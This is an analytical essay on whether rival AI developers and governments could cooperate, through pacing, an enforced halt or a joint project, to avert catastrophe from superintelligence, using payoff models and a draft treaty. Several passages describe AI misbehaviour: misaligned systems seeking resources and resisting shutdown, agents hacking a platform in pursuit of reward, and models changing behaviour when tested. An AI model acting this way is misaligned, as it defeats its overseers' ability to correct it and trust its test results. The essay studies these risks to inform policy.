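# Extreme Cooperation as a Response to Transformative AI: What It Would Require and How Likely It Is

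## What extreme cooperation means and why some think it is needed

Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most of the intellectual work people now do. Some researchers who study the possible consequences have concluded that these companies and their governments can avoid a catastrophe only by cooperating to a degree rarely seen between competitors. At their most extreme, the researchers' proposals call for an enforced stop to AI development, or for a single shared project to replace the competing ones. Critics reply that such cooperation is unnecessary or would itself cause harm.

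Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by automating most valuable work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs about as well as humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, though some writers set the bar at the most competent humans. Superintelligence, or ASI, is much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI systems able to do AI research would help build better systems, which would then do the research even better. Writers on the subject call this loop an intelligence explosion. Any date for these developments is guesswork. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and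 they add that estimates have shortened quickly since.

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour they like, but a capable system may find unintended ways to collect the reward. Even when the behaviour looks right, the system may have the wrong goal, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Those goals may lead to different behaviour only later, once people rely on the system. A misaligned superintelligence could do harm without malice or consciousness. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a system with the wrong goal would have reason to acquire resources and prevent its own shutdown.

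### A scale of cooperation

"Extreme cooperation" has no settled definition. A workable one is that rivals jointly accept large, verified and lasting limits on AI development, or merge their efforts, against their short-term interest. Existing proposals vary in strength, and the mildest do not meet this definition.

Milder forms of cooperation include shared safety standards and joint safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes rules that would make safety testing mandatory and have states monitor dangerous capabilities, without capping what anyone may build. States have a selfish reason to take part, since none gains if a rival loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

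The next step is coordinated pacing, in which all the leading developers slow down without stopping. The most detailed recent example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the small research nonprofit published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments together delay it by ten years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they do this through slower research, more transparency from the laboratories, and a spread of power across more companies and countries. Even during the slowdown, economic output might double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. People use these terms loosely, and Semafor called the same plan a "temporary pause".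 Under either name, the plan counts as extreme because it rests on a verified deal lasting years.

A more extreme form of cooperation is an enforced halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes the version favoured by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand. Later they would use it to halt frontier development until the field had justified confidence that development could resume safely, which might take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for such a halt.

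The last step is a single joint project. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a forum essay, proposes a shared AI programme under verifiable multilateral oversight. It argues that states fearing permanent subordination might otherwise attack before a rival crosses the decisive threshold. The idea has precedents in the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946, which would have placed atomic energy under an international authority. A joint project may keep building the systems that a halt forbids, and it requires rivals to share the technology rather than just refrain from developing it. A government could therefore reasonably accept either one and refuse the other.

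### The argument that nothing less will do

In its simplest form the case for extreme cooperation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Building AGI and superintelligence carries a substantial risk of catastrophe.
2. At the present pace, the work needed to make such systems safe will not be finished in time.
3. A single actor that slows down alone gains little time, because the others carry on.
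4. So only joint restraint suffices.

Barnett and Scher accept nearly all of this argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend a more moderate version, in which any acceptably safe strategy must include international cooperation, but not necessarily a halt. The argument as it stands is incomplete, because its conclusion follows only if nothing short of an agreement could slow everyone down and the restraint does not bring dangers as great as those it averts. Defenders of deterrence reject the first condition, and people who fear a halt reject the second.

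### How large is the risk?

Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and think it would probably lead to human extinction. The survey evidence supports a milder claim. Rendall and colleagues report that forty per cent of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Power-seeking AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, and expert opinion about a technology that does not exist is weak evidence either way. In a 2023 review of the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI, Rose Hadshar concluded that extreme confidence was hard to justify on either side.

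Some of the evidence is now more concrete. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations that OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published in August 2026 after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They take these as evidence that, in pursuit of reward, AI systems will knowingly break rules designed to constrain them. They also note that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour, which makes good test results less reassuring. This evidence doesn't establish how likely a disaster is, but it makes misaligned behaviour harder to dismiss as purely theoretical.

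Someone who doubts that AI will ever seek power still has other risks to consider. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a catastrophic risk as one that would kill at least 100 million people or be comparably bad if it came about, and they list five: takeover by misaligned AGI; misuse of obedient AGI by a malevolent group; a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI; a cascade of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse; and a gradual, voluntary transfer of power to machines until humans are no longer in control. These risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. If, for illustration, each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23%.

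The political scientist James Fearon has objected that nobody can constructively define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot now conceive. Rendall and colleagues answer that what is hard to conceive may still be probable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. Their answer is fair, but it only removes a reason for confidence in safety and does not supply a reason for alarm. The premise still holds if "substantial" means a few per cent or more. But the remedy has to be in proportion to the risk. A risk of a few per cent would easily justify mandatory testing, while a halt lasting decades, with all its drawbacks, would require either a much higher risk or a very heavy weight on avoiding human extinction.

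### Will the safety work be late?

People who expect alignment to be tractable under competition deny the second premise, and their argument is a serious one. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present it, safety researchers need powerful systems to study because results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones. They may also need powerful systems to help with the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align its successors, though the company disbanded the team in 2024. Google DeepMind's published approach also relies on AI to help with oversight. If safety advances mainly because capabilities do, slowing capabilities also slows safety research, so the delay does little to make AI safer. It also postpones cures for diseases and a great deal of economic growth.

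The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a toy model of AI safety. An actor has a capability frontier, the most capable AI it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the capability it could build or deploy safely. The actor is safe as long as its frontier stays within its safety range. Technical research extends the safety range, and risk evaluation tracks both the range and the frontier. When evaluation shows that the frontier is about to exceed the safety range, the frontier has to stop advancing. Carlsmith calls the ability to stop it "capability restraint", and a developer in a race has little of it. Much current safety research consists of evaluations, audits and forecasts, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that these are of little use to someone who cannot act on their warnings.

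They also argue that racing leaves less time to use each generation of AI systems for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation is the best available for only half as long before a more dangerous one replaces it. An optimist could reply that if AI labour improves steeply with capability, nearly all the useful safety work will come from the last generation before the dangerous one, so losing time with earlier models hardly matters. But relying on AI labour in this way still requires developers to hold off on the dangerous generation long enough to do that work, which a race makes difficult.

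Some of the work is not technical. Legislatures deliberate slowly, and no advance in machine learning will by itself settle what the United States and China would each do if the other were about to win. The second premise is strongest for this kind of work. It remains open for technical work because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit, nobody knows how much labour alignment will take. However, the objection about studying frontier models is stronger against a halt than against pacing. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the scenario's recommended treaty would slow the race while still advancing research on aligning and controlling AI.

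### What a careful leader could do alone

The third premise draws on the familiar worry that if one country slows down by itself, others will continue. In *AI 2040*'s story, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* tells it, American analysts keep making this argument about China. The United States also has competitors besides China. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When many developers can act and they disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may decide for everybody.

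Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson in a 2024 essay that was reportedly read in Washington. He argued that the United States should race hard because a healthy lead would give it "room to maneuver". It could use some of that lead to work on safety at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have likewise said that democracies should reach AGI before authoritarian states do. This position contradicts the third premise, because a leader two years ahead can slow down for nearly two years without anyone else's agreement.

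Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone can hold such a lead, because returns to extra computing power diminish, so pushing the frontier costs more than catching up with it. Rivals can also train on a leader's outputs or steal the model. On a five-level scale of security, where the highest level would withstand attacks by the best-resourced states, they put AI companies in 2025 at level two or three. Rendall and colleagues add that China might start a preventive war before the lead became decisive, that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home, and that the present administration has shown little interest in using a lead to improve safety. Only this last objection is specific to one government, and it could lapse when that government leaves office.

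Aschenbrenner and his critics are partly, if implicitly, disagreeing about the second premise, because whether a lead is long enough depends on how much time alignment needs. A modest lead may cover a few more months of work, but no lead anyone has claimed is close to the decades that Barnett and Scher think alignment could take.

Advocates of cooperation also face a difficulty because they often argue that China is not racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues report Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-associated actors constructed almost all of the narrative that it is, and they observe that Washington's repeated loosening of chip export controls hardly looks like racing either. If they are right, an agreement should be easier to reach. But an American slowdown would also gain more time than the third premise allows, at least against China, which would make an agreement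 less urgent. Advocates can still argue that an agreement is needed if China is not racing yet but would start if provoked, as Rendall and colleagues believe. However, China's public record of not racing is only limited evidence of what it would do if the United States slowed down.

### Deterrence in place of agreement

States might be able to slow one another without an agreement. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a regime modelled on nuclear deterrence. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, any state that made a bid for superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centre. This expectation would deter every state from trying. MAIM is attractive because it relies on the fear of being dominated or destroyed,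 which states already have, rather than on trust. The proposal is based on all three numbered premises, but not on the claim that agreement is the only way to get everyone to hold back.

The objections concern stability. Barnett and Scher note that the scheme needs security strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Today's giant data centres may meet both conditions, but better defences could change that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would remain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power striking another over an activity that looks harmless, though they recall that the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba. The threat is therefore credible only to people who already believe in superintelligence. The Lowy Institute's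 *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the prospect of mutual destruction no longer deters in a winner-takes-all race for AGI.

Even a working MAIM would be temporary. Algorithms and chips keep improving, so at some point a project will no longer need a data centre large enough to bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether states should pursue deterrence at all, but suggest that it might give cooperation time to work. That seems to be the most one can claim for deterrence at present. It weakens the argument that states must reach an agreement first, but not the argument that they must reach one eventually.

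### Could a halt do harm?

A halt would postpone the benefits of AI, and people would die of diseases that faster development might have cured. It could also be dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger stems largely from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states can miscalculate because they don't know one another's capabilities. She thinks faster development could be stabilising, and that a decade's delay would prolong that period. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same collection, arguing that fast development is already leading developers to cut corners and threatens accidents, misuse or war.

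Barnett and Scher want a halt but acknowledge that it would be difficult to implement, would slow the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy. They also compare four possible courses for the world by how high each risk would be.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project that races to dominance | High | Low | High | High |
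| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are the judgements of two advocates, and a critic would fill in the table differently. In the top right-hand cell, even these advocates rate a halt no better than today's arrangements on the risk that some harmful order, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent. Anyone able to prevent a kind of computation everywhere would have a great deal of power. A halt would also get harder to maintain over time. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to bring superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware in the long run, so monitoring would have to become more intrusive or it would fail. For these reasons, someone could accept all three premises but reject a halt and accept a milder step on the scale.

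### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is a mistake even for a selfish state, and even if most of what racers believe is true. Racers think a race makes sense because AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument as a series of payoffs to one state, in which only the order of the numbers matters.

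| Outcome for one state | Racers' view | Adding the risks of a race | Doubting the decisive advantage | Adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The racers see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The payoffs in the last column make it a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With these numbers, the required probability is anything above one third.

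The middle of the argument is weaker than it looks. The paper describes racing as no longer the dominant strategy in the third column. Racing is no longer better in every case, but it still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0), so a cautious government would race. The conclusion therefore depends on the last step, where the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 because cooperation lowers the risks, and that increase presupposes cooperation that works. The paper mentions another route to the conclusion only in a footnote. If human extinction is much worse than domination by a rival, a race between two states might be worse than letting the rival win, and then holding back would be right whatever the other side did.

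The paper says that the likelihood of cooperation is "outside the scope of this paper", and so are the policy steps that would bring it about. It does argue that cooperation is far from unrealistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race. It also does not say what a state should do if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what, because, in its view, no actor is guaranteed to race.

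## Why developers race even when they would prefer to slow down

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, wrote that many AI companies would prefer to take fewer risks than competition pushes them to take. The usual explanation is that they take the risks anyway because they worry that others will carry on. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, sums up this reasoning as "if we don't build it, then they will", but disputes it.

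Whether the reasoning holds depends on the payoffs. In *Against racing to AGI*, only the order of the payoffs matters, and the order alone does not determine how much a developer must trust its rival before it slows down. An example with explicit risks can illustrate how much trust is needed, even if the numbers are made up.

### An invented example

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. They split it equally if both slow down or both race, but if only one races, that developer takes the whole prize. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both slow down and 30% if either races. These numbers are invented.

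In the first case, each developer counts a catastrophe as 0, no worse than losing. If both slow down, each can expect 95% of 50, or 47.5. A developer that races alone can expect 70% of 100, or 70, while the one that slows down gets nothing. If both race, each can expect 35. Racing is therefore better whether the rival slows down (70 against 47.5) or races (35 against 0). The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and each can expect 35, although each could expect 47.5 if both slowed down. A promise to slow down would not help by itself, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

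Now imagine that a catastrophe counts as −100 for everyone, whoever causes it.

| Outcome for one developer | Catastrophe counts as 0 | Catastrophe counts as −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| It races, the rival slows down | 70 | 40 |
| Both race | 35 | 5 |
| It slows down, the rival races | 0 | −30 |

Racing alone now has a slightly lower payoff than slowing down together, so the game has become a stag hunt. But neither developer can be sure that the other will slow down. Slowing down gets a developer 2.5 more than racing if its rival also slows down, but 35 less if the rival races. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is better only if 2.5*p* is greater than 35(1 − *p*), which means that *p* must be above 35/37.5, or about 93%. A developer that wants to slow down will therefore still race if it is only 90% sure that its rival will slow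 down.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad the developers think a catastrophe would be. The prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt when they count it as worse than −90. The required confidence is 56% at −200 and about 13% at −1,000. But a developer that is certain its rival will race does better to race too, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be, because in this example one racer is enough to raise the risk to 30%.

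People who expect to die in a catastrophe should count it as far worse than losing a market, but a company might not. Askell and colleagues point out that a company cannot pay more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than that. Its financial loss from human extinction would be about the same as from bankruptcy. Executives may therefore personally prefer to slow down if their rivals do (a stag hunt), while their company does better by racing whatever its rivals do (a prisoner's dilemma).

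More rivals make the problem harder. Suppose there are four rivals who decide independently, one defector is enough to spoil the result, and the payoffs are otherwise unchanged. The developer then needs 93% confidence that all four will slow down, which requires about 98% confidence in each. With only 93% confidence in each, the chance that all four would slow down is about 75%. Real rivals watch one another, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent. If they tended to slow down or race together, the required confidence in each would be lower than 98%, though never below 93%.

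### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. A developer should cooperate if cooperating has the higher expected value, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. They derive from this five factors that make cooperation more attractive, each corresponding to one part of the example. The last column below shows how confident a developer would need to be that the other will cooperate if that one payoff moved five points in favor of cooperation.

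| Factor | What it is in the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust: the other will probably cooperate | The probability that the rival slows down | 93%, as before, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside: cooperating together pays well | Both slow down: 42.5 | 82% |
| Low exposure: cooperating alone costs little | It slows down, the rival races: −30 | 92% |
| Low advantage: exploiting a cooperator pays little | It races, the rival slows down: 40 | 82% |
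| Shared downside: defecting together is bad | Both race: 5 | 92% |

The differences in the last column come from the lopsided payoffs. Adding five points for slowing down together triples the gain from matching a cooperative rival, from 2.5 to 7.5, while taking five points off a loss of 35 makes little difference. Taking away a cheat's profits therefore does more good than compensating the victim, though the ranking could change with other payoffs.

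Some of these levers already work in other industries. Customers reduce the advantage of skimping on safety by paying less for unsafe products, regulators by imposing fines, and courts by awarding damages. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not compete by skipping safety work. These pressures are weaker in AI because buyers cannot easily judge whether a complex model is safe, the developers themselves may not know, and much of the harm may fall on people who did not buy the product.

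Trust and incentives also affect each other. If a company shows that it has become more willing to cooperate, its rival has more reason to cooperate too, and signs that it has become less willing have the opposite effect. Companies that expect to deal with each other again also have more reason to cooperate, because they have reputations to protect and retaliation to fear. Askell and colleagues therefore think that one-off games like the example above make cooperation look harder than it is. But they add that very rapid AI progress would make the real situation more like a one-off game, since a single round might decide the outcome.

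The analysis also assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues admit that this may be wrong, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they present their paper as a study of the more pessimistic cases. A more important limit is that they define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of safety work while continuing to compete. Extreme cooperation requires much more. A developer that secretly continues during a halt gains far more than one that skips a few tests, and the developers that kept the agreement lose more. A more ambitious agreement therefore increases both the exposure and the advantage, and the shared upside has to grow enough to outweigh them.

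### Number of rivals, hostility and information

The invented example treats the risks as fixed, but real developers choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice in a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

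A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. At *e* = 0, teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, which measures how much capability matters relative to recklessness. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* times *e*, where *e* is the level of hostility between teams. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. These effects balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least as large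 as *en*. A disaster is therefore more likely when there are more teams or more hostility, and less likely when capability matters more relative to recklessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas with µ = 1, which means dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

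| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Reducing hostility lowers the risk of disaster in every row, and so does having fewer teams. A merger might do both, which is one argument for a joint project. But extra teams make the race safer when capability matters much more than recklessness and teams know only their own capability. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

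Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that the race is safest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. This need not conflict with Askell and colleagues' view that openness can build trust, because the two papers are about different information. Armstrong and colleagues show the danger of knowing how capable a rival is, while trust depends on knowing whether the rival is keeping its promises. An agreement would ideally reveal whether everyone was taking the agreed precautions without revealing how close anyone was to finishing. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of trust.

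The percentages depend on arbitrary assumptions, such as an even spread of capability, so they should not be treated as forecasts. The model also leaves out the reason the invented example became a stag hunt. In the model, a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's success, so a team fears even extinction only as much as losing to that rival. Armstrong and colleagues say that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous outcome, but the model does not include them, so it is best read as a description of what happens if nobody cooperates.

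### Is AI harder to coordinate than weapons?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, argues that coordination on AI is structurally harder than it was on nuclear weapons. The title refers to working hours, which have fallen much less than Keynes expected in 1930 even though productivity has grown about eightfold. Dasdan's explanation is that any firm that used its gains to shorten the working day would lose ground to firms that expanded output, and that AI developers are in the same trap. According to the paper, a situation is a trap of this kind if and only if it meets five conditions:

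1. Several independent actors each make their own decision.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and one actor's pursuit of advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
5. Nobody can effectively enforce restraint, for instance because there is no higher authority or because cheating is hard to detect.

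The first version of the invented example meets the first four conditions, but the second version does not meet the third. Under Dasdan's own proof, universal restraint can be a stable outcome when that condition fails, because seeking an advantage then does not always bring a better result. The conclusion about AI therefore depends on whether a lone racer does better than a developer that joins in mutual restraint. A lone racer does not do better if a catastrophe is likely enough and bad enough.

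Dasdan also may not apply the third condition strictly. Dasdan lists bank runs among the situations that meet all five conditions, but a depositor who is sure that nobody else will withdraw has no reason to withdraw either, so a bank run is a stag hunt. Deposit insurance stopped runs on insured deposits by removing the fear of being last in the queue, without changing what depositors wanted. If a stag hunt can be mistaken for an inescapable trap in banking, the same could be true of AI.

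To compare AI with weapons, Dasdan rates each of the five conditions as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000), then multiplies the ratings and takes the fifth root. Nuclear security, climate change and bank runs each score 1,000, while AGI or superintelligence scores 3,981. The abstract describes the difference as "orders-of-magnitude", but AI's score is only about four times as high. The scores also depend on Dasdan's own ratings, on a scale Dasdan calls "somewhat arbitrary". If the three conditions rated extreme for AI were rated high instead, AI would score the same as nuclear weapons. A score of 1,000 evidently does not rule out cooperation, because Dasdan treats nuclear arms control as a case in which coordination succeeded.

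Dasdan's reasons for the ratings are better than the arithmetic. He compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions, including how easily others can enter the field, how well outsiders can check compliance, and whether civilian and military uses can be separated. Katzke and Futerman largely agree on the last point about AI in general in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They draw on research suggesting that states can most easily control a technology when its military uses look different from its civilian ones and when it is not yet integrated into the economy. General-purpose AI meets neither condition, so inspectors would have to look at so much that they would learn a rival's secrets, and the rival might prefer an arms race.

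But Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence is different. It would need the very largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and nobody's economy can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing about AI can be controlled, but they admit that better algorithms or training spread across many sites could make such projects harder to recognise. The companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell general-purpose models, so the next step towards it may look like an ordinary new product.

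Dasdan's main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about such weapons. This shows how quickly competition can override good intentions. However, these countries were already at war with each other, and neither had reason to think that its own drones might destroy it. The case that AI is harder to limit by agreement than nuclear weapons is therefore fairly strong for AI as a whole, but weaker for a narrow agreement about the largest projects. The claim that AI is a unique case rests mostly on the assumption that falling behind would be permanent.

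### Can a race be irrational for a selfish state?

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption of a decisive advantage and try to use it to argue against racing. Racers must also assume that governments are rational, understand what is at stake, and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if all this is true, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it, for three reasons.

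The first danger is preventive war, since a state might attack to stop a rival from building a superintelligence that could neutralize its nuclear deterrent. The state building it could escape this danger only in three cases. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but then they are not racing and there is less reason to race against them. It might hide the project, though hiding one this large would be very difficult. Or its rivals might think they could win, in which case the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

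The second danger is loss of control. A decisive advantage requires capabilities to jump quickly, since otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or intervene. A quick jump also leaves little time to adapt methods of control that worked on weaker systems. If developers are right that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage, then losing control is both more likely and more damaging, because the escaped system could defeat the world's armies.

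The third danger is that winning could bring a dictatorship at home, which would defeat the purpose of a race meant to protect American democracy from Chinese authoritarianism. This is a powerful objection for citizens. But a theory that assumes states are selfish also has to allow for selfish leaders, and the prospect of dictatorship is less likely to restrain the people who would hold the power.

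Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They also claim that states would need only modest confidence in each other. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, so verification could be far from perfect.

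The gap between 11% and the 93% of the invented example comes entirely from the assumptions. The threshold depends on how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone, compared with the cost of being the only one to hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's table, mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone 2, while in the invented example they are worth 42.5 and 40. Katzke and Futerman say that the threshold falls as mutual restraint becomes better relative to mutual racing, but that comparison is not enough to determine the threshold. Mutual racing is worth only 5 in the invented example, far less than mutual restraint, yet the threshold is still 93%.

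Another example in Katzke and Futerman's paper is much less encouraging than their table. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Washington considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build superintelligence. The example illustrates how a government might reason and is not an estimate, but it shows that a state can take the danger seriously and still need a great deal of reassurance before it holds back.

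In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a paper that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a loss of control has to be before a moratorium is in a state's interest. They model two states. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly but without that risk. The 15% comes from their reading of expert surveys.

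For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas imply that neither would gain by breaking a joint pause alone if both count a catastrophe as at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Below 1.6, they race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where each should pause only if the other does. From 8.9 upward, each should pause even if the other races, because a state that pauses may still win, and win safely. That never happens in the invented example, where a single racer creates the whole risk.

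These thresholds fall if the states are less sure what it takes to build superintelligence. Doubling that uncertainty in the model lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Racing is least attractive when no state can be confident that it would win by racing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, likewise suggests that adding the cumulative risks of AI to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

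States would find Roussel and colleagues' moratorium easier to accept than the halt described by Barnett and Scher, because they would still expect to get superintelligence eventually. They would lose more by giving it up for decades. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model also treats each country as a single rational decision-maker. In practice, a president who faces an election in two years may care more about that period than about the country's long-term interest.

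Their results are also less hopeful when one state is ahead. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both behave alike, it gains nothing by racing against a rival that pauses, since it would probably win anyway. But the trailing state will accept a joint pause only if it counts a catastrophe as at least about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. If both states count it as twice as bad, the leader pauses and the trailing state races. A joint pause may therefore require concessions to the trailing state, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits, which would make winning matter less.

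The two sides may also disagree about how bad or how likely a catastrophe would be, even if both are rational. Katzke and Futerman suggest that states could build trust simply by showing each other that they are rational, but this would not remove the disagreement. In the invented example, a developer that counts a catastrophe as −80 instead of −100 gets 46 from racing and 43.5 from slowing down, even if it trusts its rival completely. A cautious developer therefore needs to be confident that its rival is both honest and sufficiently afraid of a catastrophe. Verification can help show that a rival is keeping an agreement, but a rival that sees little danger has no reason to sign one.

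## What an enforced international halt would require

Even if the American and Chinese governments both feared a catastrophe enough to want a halt, they would still have to agree on what to forbid, how to check on each other and what to do about everyone else. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted one possible agreement, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They describe its numbers as guesses that negotiators would have to revise. Miotti and Wasil's earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also proposed banning AI development above a set amount of computation.

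### Who would have to take part

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. Both figures are for how long other developers would take to reach the current frontier, and nobody knows how far superintelligence is beyond that.

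The six-month figure may be too low. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. It therefore suggests that domestic regulation could come first and an international agreement later. But MIRI thinks making AI safe might take decades, so the draft aims to include every country.

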